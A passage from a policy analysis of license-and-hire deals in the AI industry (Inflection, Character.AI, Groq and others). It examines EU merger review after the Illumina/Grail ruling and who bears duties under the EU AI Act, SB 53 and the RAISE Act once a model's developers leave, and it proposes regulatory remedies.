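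The European Commission first used this approach on Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines that was buying Grail, the developer of a blood test for cancer. Grail had no sales in the EU, but Belgium, France, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway asked for a review, and the Commission agreed. It prohibited the purchase in 2022 and later fined Illumina €432 million for completing it before the review had ended.

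On September 3, 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union set aside a lower court's ruling in the Commission's favor and annulled the Commission's decisions to review the Illumina deal. According to the law firm Covington, the court drew on the history, context and purpose of Article 22 to conclude that a national authority cannot ask the Commission to examine a deal that falls below the thresholds in its own country's law. The judges called those thresholds "an important guarantee of foreseeability and legal certainty" for companies, as quoted in MLex's *Illumina’s EU court win sees judges stand up for dealmakers’ rights*.

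The Inflection case depended on the practice that the judges had just rejected. In July 2024 the Commission had invited member states to refer the deal, and seven had done so. The Commission had until September 19 to decide whether to accept the referrals. All seven states withdrew their requests before then, and on September 18 the Commission announced that it would take no decision. Its view that the deal was a concentration therefore appears only in a press statement. Microsoft disagreed, as the law firm Bird & Bird notes in *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval?*, but had no decision to challenge in court.

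The Dutch authority, the ACM, had been one of the seven. It explained in *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* that it had worried about losing an innovative newcomer whose user base had grown substantially in a short time. The CMA had found that Pi struggled to keep its users, and its account is probably more reliable because it had seen both companies' internal documents. But the ACM's complaint was that nobody in the EU would get to assess the deal.

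### Ways to review small deals

The ACM asked for a "call-in power", which would let it review selected deals below the normal thresholds or refer them to the Commission. Mondaq's *CJEU decision in Illumina/Grail case restores clarity on Article 22 ECMR referrals* lists Denmark, Ireland and Italy among the countries that already have one, and suggests that these powers may soften the judgment's effect. Italy used its power in 2024 on Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among AI chips. It referred the deal to the Commission, which approved it without conditions that December.

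Luxembourg had no merger control of its own, according to Ashurst's *EU merger control*, and Article 22 was written partly for such countries. In a case about two drinks distributors, the EU's General Court confirmed that the Commission can in principle accept referral requests from Luxembourg (the European Commission's *Brasserie Nationale and Munhowen v Commission*). Luxembourg could thus refer a deal that the Netherlands could not, though it would have to show that the deal threatened competition in Luxembourg.

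Authorities can also act after a deal has closed. In its 2023 *Towercast* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a national authority can treat an unreviewed merger as a possible abuse of a dominant position. This applies only if the hiring company is already dominant. Among the main deals, Nvidia's with Groq looks like the most plausible candidate.

Call-in powers bring back some of the uncertainty that the judges objected to, because companies cannot tell from their accounts whether officials will want to review a deal. This can also hurt startups, since a buyer may hesitate or pay less. A threshold based on price, like Germany's, is more predictable. But the Inflection deal met Germany's price threshold and still escaped review, so a country that wants to review similar deals would also need a clear and fairly low threshold for local users.

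### The new merger guidelines

The Commission has rewritten its 2004 and 2008 merger guidelines. It published a draft on April 30, 2026, and EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reported that the Commission adopted the final version on December 7. The new guidelines apply to mergers that companies notify after January 1, 2027.

The Commission's draft merger guidelines concern how officials judge a merger's effects, not what counts as one. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* lists the Commission's guidance on jurisdiction separately, and the turnover thresholds are in the Merger Regulation itself. When Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, announced the draft, she said, "We don't change the regulation, but we evolve in the way we read it", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation*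 (2026). EUbusiness's list of the main changes does not include a rule on hiring deals.

Some of the changes could still affect such a deal if it reached the Commission. The guidelines cover "killer acquisitions", purchases that remove a future competitor, for the first time. The draft also discussed mergers that reduce competition for workers, which could matter for AI engineers. *Reflections on the European Commission's draft Merger Guidelines* (Zoido and Avagliano, 2026) examines this addition.

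The guidelines also introduce an "Innovation Shield" for harmless mergers involving startups and research projects. If it makes ordinary purchases feel safer, some companies may buy a startup instead of licensing its technology and hiring its staff. But the effect will probably be small, because few startups reach the thresholds for EU review.

Olivier Guersent, who led the Commission's competition department until 2025, argued that officials should treat a company's workforce as an asset when they assess mergers. PYMNTS reports the remark alongside the Inflection, Character.AI and Windsurf deals. The Commission had already gone some way toward this approach in the Inflection case, but making it a general rule would not have brought that deal under review, because the deal would still not have met the thresholds.

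### Character.AI, Windsurf, Groq and Poolside

No European authority appears to have announced a review of Google's deals with Character.AI and Windsurf, or of Nvidia's with Groq and Poolside. Some may have looked at these deals privately, since authorities do not always disclose early inquiries. Price would have been little obstacle to a review by the Bundeskartellamt, because all four deals were worth well over €400 million, but it would have had to find out how many customers each startup had in Germany.

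Since January 2025, the CMA has had a wider power to review deals. It can review one if one company supplies at least 33% of some product or service in the UK and has UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a sufficient connection to the country. The two no longer need to supply the same thing. In the case of Pi, the CMA credited the hiring company with website visits that stayed with the startup, which it would not have to do under this test.

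However, the CMA normally has only four months to begin an in-depth investigation, from the closing of the deal or from when the main facts became public, whichever is later. That time has almost certainly run out for Google's two deals, and probably for the Groq deal. If Nvidia and Poolside closed their deal when the news broke in August 2026, the CMA has until about the end of December.

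## Who answers to regulators for a model after its developers leave

Damages compensate people after a product has hurt them, while AI laws try to prevent the harm by requiring companies to document their models, report accidents and correct faults. After a license-and-hire deal, the company with these duties may no longer employ anyone who can carry them out.

### Four parts of accountability

Suppose Pi had started giving dangerous medical advice in April 2024, a month after Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff. Some company would have had to answer to the authorities for it. To fix the problem properly, that company would also have needed knowledge of how Pi's developers had built it, the power to change it or switch it off, and enough money, computers and engineers.

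Normally one company has legal responsibility for a model, the power to change it, the knowledge of how it works, and the resources to maintain it. After its deal with Microsoft, Inflection was still legally responsible for Pi and could still change it or switch it off. But nearly everyone who knew how the model worked and where it tended to fail now worked for Microsoft. Inflection also had fewer resources, because much of the license fee went to its investors. Microsoft had plenty of engineers and computers but no authority over Pi. Apart from some engineering help during a transition period, it is not known to have promised to look after the product.

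A company that controls a model but knows little about it can still shut the product down or restrict who uses it, which is crude but sometimes enough. Engineers who have left may understand the model, but they can only give warnings, and may hesitate to do so if they owe their old employer confidentiality. Startups often lose engineers, and a company that runs someone else's open model never had the knowledge, but a license-and-hire deal is worse because so many people leave at once.

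### Providers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most duties on the provider, which is the company that develops an AI model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The developer trains a model, and a system is a product built on that model, such as a chatbot app, so a single chatbot can have two providers. Hiring the people who built a model does not make a company the model's provider.

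The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider must keep technical documentation up to date, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also keep assessing and reducing that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

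The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026. According to its *General FAQ*, providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that reached the market before August 2025, including those Inflection and Character.AI released before their deals.

A hiring company that uses the licensed model unchanged becomes the provider of its product but usually not of the model. The European Commission treats the developer that first supplied the model as the model's provider, even if the developer supplied it outside the EU and only the hiring company's product reaches Europe. If Microsoft had built Inflection's model into a product for European customers, Inflection would have been the model's provider, even though almost everyone who had trained it had left.

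A developer can avoid being the model's provider by clearly ruling out any use of the model in the EU. A company that uses it there anyway then becomes the provider. This won't help most startups, because a hiring company that pays hundreds of millions of dollars for a license presumably wants to use the technology in Europe.

A hiring company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data) becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes how general, capable or risky the model is. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original. Inflection said in 2023 that it had trained Inflection-2 with about 10²⁵ operations, so by that test Microsoft would have needed more than about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to become the provider of its own version. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications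 currently reach this level.

If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, its threshold for a general-purpose model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³ operations. Suppose that a startup trained such a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A company that hired the people who trained it would know this figure, so it could use up to a third of it, 2 × 10²⁴, to modify the model without becoming the provider. That is 60 times as much as a company that didn't know the figure could use.

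Even above the threshold, the modifier's documentation has to cover only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also meet the duties for such models. Compute is a poor guide to danger here, since undoing a model's safety training takes very little of it. The Commission could still decide that a modification that used little compute had changed the risk enough to give the modifier duties, but its guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority over how the law is interpreted.

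If the hiring company trains a new model using only what its new staff know, it is the provider of that model and has all the usual duties. The startup remains the provider of the old model.

Companies can also change roles without any deal. Character.AI replaced its own models with adapted open ones, so whoever released the open models is probably their provider, and Character.AI is the provider of the app. A chatbot's provider must design it to tell people they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

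A July 2026 amendment to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act treats buying a model's developer differently from licensing its model. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has exclusive authority over most products built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same "undertaking", developed both the model and the product. If Microsoft had bought Inflection, the AI Office would have supervised the model and any Microsoft product built on it. Under a license, it supervises the model, and national authorities generally supervise the product unless it is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Officials who notice a fault in the product may therefore have no authority over the company that holds the model's documentation.

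A remaining company also has to keep up with new rules. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Act has banned AI systems since December 2, 2026 if they can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent and lack adequate safeguards. A startup that still runs an image generator has to add those safeguards even if the engineers who built it have left.

### Frontier developers in California and New York

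California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws address catastrophes, such as an AI model helping someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people, rather than the kind of harm Character.AI's users allege.

The laws apply to a "frontier developer", someone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The definitions in AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are almost identical.

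All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

A startup that trained a frontier model remains its frontier developer no matter how many of its staff leave. A hiring company that uses the model unchanged did not train it, so the duty to report incidents stays with the startup. But if something goes wrong in the hiring company's product, that company will find out first, and neither law clearly requires it to tell the startup.

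Licensing a frontier model may count as deploying it under SB 53, which defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. A startup that licensed an unreleased frontier model might have to publish its report before handing the model over. The hiring company could argue that the law exempts the transfer because it took the model mainly to develop it further.

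| What the hiring company does | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the licensed model unchanged | The startup is usually the model's provider; the hiring company is the product's | The startup is the frontier developer if it trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Fine-tunes it | The hiring company becomes the modified model's provider if the change is significant, usually more than a third of the original compute | The hiring company may be the frontier developer if the combined compute passes 10²⁶, but the wording is unclear |
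| Uses only the know-how | The hiring company is the provider of its new model | The hiring company is the frontier developer if the new model passes 10²⁶ |

### Could a split take a company below the thresholds?

Neither state's law would have covered Inflection-2, which was trained with about a tenth of the compute at which the laws apply. A license-and-hire deal with a startup that trained models above that threshold could raise real problems.

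Suppose a startup trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a hiring company licenses it and adds 4 × 10²⁵ of its own. Both laws count later modifications together with the original training, so the result, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, is a frontier model. It is less clear whether anyone is its frontier developer, because the definition requires that a person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and neither company has used that much by itself. Officials would probably count the original training toward the hiring company's total, because the laws expressly include it when a developer modifies an earlier model. That is the more sensible reading, but no court appears to have considered it.

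The revenue threshold is easier to stay under. It counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share a controller with it. If Google bought a frontier developer that earned $60 million a year, Google's revenue would make the startup a large frontier developer. If Google instead licensed the technology and hired the founders, the startup would stay in the lower tier. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates might include major investors, but the definition requires control, which a small stake would not normally give.

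New York's attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller remaining company would still have to report incidents, but it would not face these penalties for failing to do so.

The license fee might push a startup into the upper tier. Neither law defines gross revenue, which would normally include a license fee. If a startup had trained a frontier model and received $6 billion, the price of Poolside's license, it could count as a large frontier developer the following year. It could then drop out a year later, depending on how its accountants spread the payment over time. The rules would therefore happen to be strictest just after the deal, which is probably when a remaining company needs the most supervision.

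Under New York's RAISE bill as introduced, a company that acquired all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model would have become the responsible developer. Another clause would have required judges to disregard the legal separation between affiliated companies that had arranged their structure to avoid liability. The final Act's definitions and penalties include neither rule. The rules would not have covered license-and-hire deals anyway, because a startup that grants a non-exclusive license keeps its rights, and the two companies are not usually affiliates.

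### What Character.AI changed for minors

Character.AI made its main changes for children after its founders left. In December 2024 it announced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers, and it added parental controls in 2025. In October 2025 it said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25, and that it would introduce new age checks.

Character.AI's ban on teenagers is good evidence that a remaining company can act without the people who built its product. The company kept about 100 employees, the app and its revenue after the deal. The ban also required little knowledge of how the models worked, since it is easier to remove teenagers from a chatbot than to make the chatbot safe for them. There is little reason to think the founders would have acted sooner, since, according to Kentucky, they left Google partly to escape its caution.

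However, the company announced the ban more than a year after the deal, and only after several families had sued it. Kentucky alleges that the company's chatbots encouraged self-harm in 2025, and state officials doubt that its age records are accurate. By October 2026 the company was bankrupt and could no longer promise to maintain any of these measures itself.

### Pi and Inflection's promises

In August 2024, five months after the deal with Microsoft, Inflection limited free use of Pi. Its new chief executive, Sean White, told Axios that some people sent many messages a minute for hours at a time, and that the company could use fewer chips without affecting many users (*Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot*, 2024). Techzine's *Remnant of Inflection AI restricts use of chatbot Pi* attributed the limits to the loss of nearly all the staff and the cost of computing. Both explanations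 are plausible, and neither has much to do with safety.

Inflection also worked with the non-profit Data Transfer Initiative to let users export their conversations, according to VentureBeat's *Inflection AI bets on porting Pi chatbot data amid enterprise shift*. This was considerate toward users who might want to leave a declining product, but it doesn't show whether anyone was still checking Pi's responses.

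In July 2023 Inflection was one of seven companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The commitments included internal and external testing of new models before release and protection of unreleased weights. It is unclear how far Inflection kept them after March 2024. Inflection may have had little to do, because the commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any available in July 2023, and a startup without its research team was unlikely to build one. Suleyman, who represented Inflection at the White House, now works for Microsoft, whose commitments cover what he builds there but not Pi.

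Inflection signed a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months after the team left. The signatories agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Inflection does not appear to have published one. It had already switched to adapting models for business customers when it signed, so that change of direction does little to excuse the omission.

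The number of people still at a company probably matters more than what the company has promised. Adept had four people in August 2025 and could hardly have tested and maintained an AI model used by many customers.

### Possible remedies

Critics of these deals have mostly asked for stricter merger review. Siegel Singh, for example, argues that unreviewed deals can reduce safety, but does not suggest how regulators should supervise the models left behind. Four remedies might help regulators do this. Each has some precedent, though nobody appears to have proposed any of them specifically for license-and-hire deals.

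**Handing over safety documentation.** Before leaving, the developers would write down how they trained the model, what their tests found and which faults they knew about. EU law already requires something similar when a company changes another's product so that it becomes a high-risk system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the company making the change may become the new provider. Article 25 of the AI Act then generally requires the original provider to cooperate and supply information. But that rule moves information from the startup to whoever uses its technology, while after a license-and-hire deal, the people still running the old product need information from engineers who now work at the hiring company.

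This would take some of the engineers' time, in deals that both sides want to finish quickly. Lawyers might also advise against it, since a written list of known faults is useful evidence for anyone who later sues. The document would also omit anything that nobody thought to ask about before the engineers left. I expect it would work best if the engineers also remained available for a short period.

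The license could name the company that must monitor each copy of the model, report incidents and deal with regulators. The closest precedent is the abandoned New York clause about companies that acquire all the rights in a model. Naming a party would cost little and could close the gap in incident reporting, if the hiring company agreed to tell the startup about problems it found. But a contract cannot move duties that a statute places on the provider or developer. If the license made the hiring company responsible for the startup's own product, the hiring company would want control over that product, and the deal would start to look like an acquisition.

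A continuing-support rule would require the hiring company to help maintain the old product for, say, a year. Microsoft's promise of engineering help to Inflection shows that companies will sometimes agree to this voluntarily. Apart from the engineers' time, the main drawback is legal risk. If the hiring company helps run a dangerous chatbot, claimants can use that as evidence that it knowingly assisted the startup, so its lawyers may advise it to stay away. Lawmakers could protect companies that provide only safety fixes, but a broad protection would remove a possible source of compensation for injured users.

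The RAISE Act comes closest to requiring notice of a license-and-hire deal to AI regulators. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with New York's Department of Financial Services, and renew it whenever ownership of a frontier model changes or the information in the statement changes materially. A non-exclusive license does not transfer ownership. But the statement must name three contacts, so a developer whose contacts all left for the hiring company would probably have to file again. The department can also ask for more information and make rules (Davis Polk, 2026), so it could probably require notice when a developer licenses its weights or loses most of its safety staff, without a new law.

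The rule would require little paperwork, but it would apply only to large frontier developers and would not have covered Inflection or Character.AI. To include companies like them, legislators would have to base the duty on the number of users instead of compute and revenue. They would also have to decide what officials should do with the notice, because a regulator that cannot order tests or restrict the product can do little after learning that a chatbot has lost its developers.
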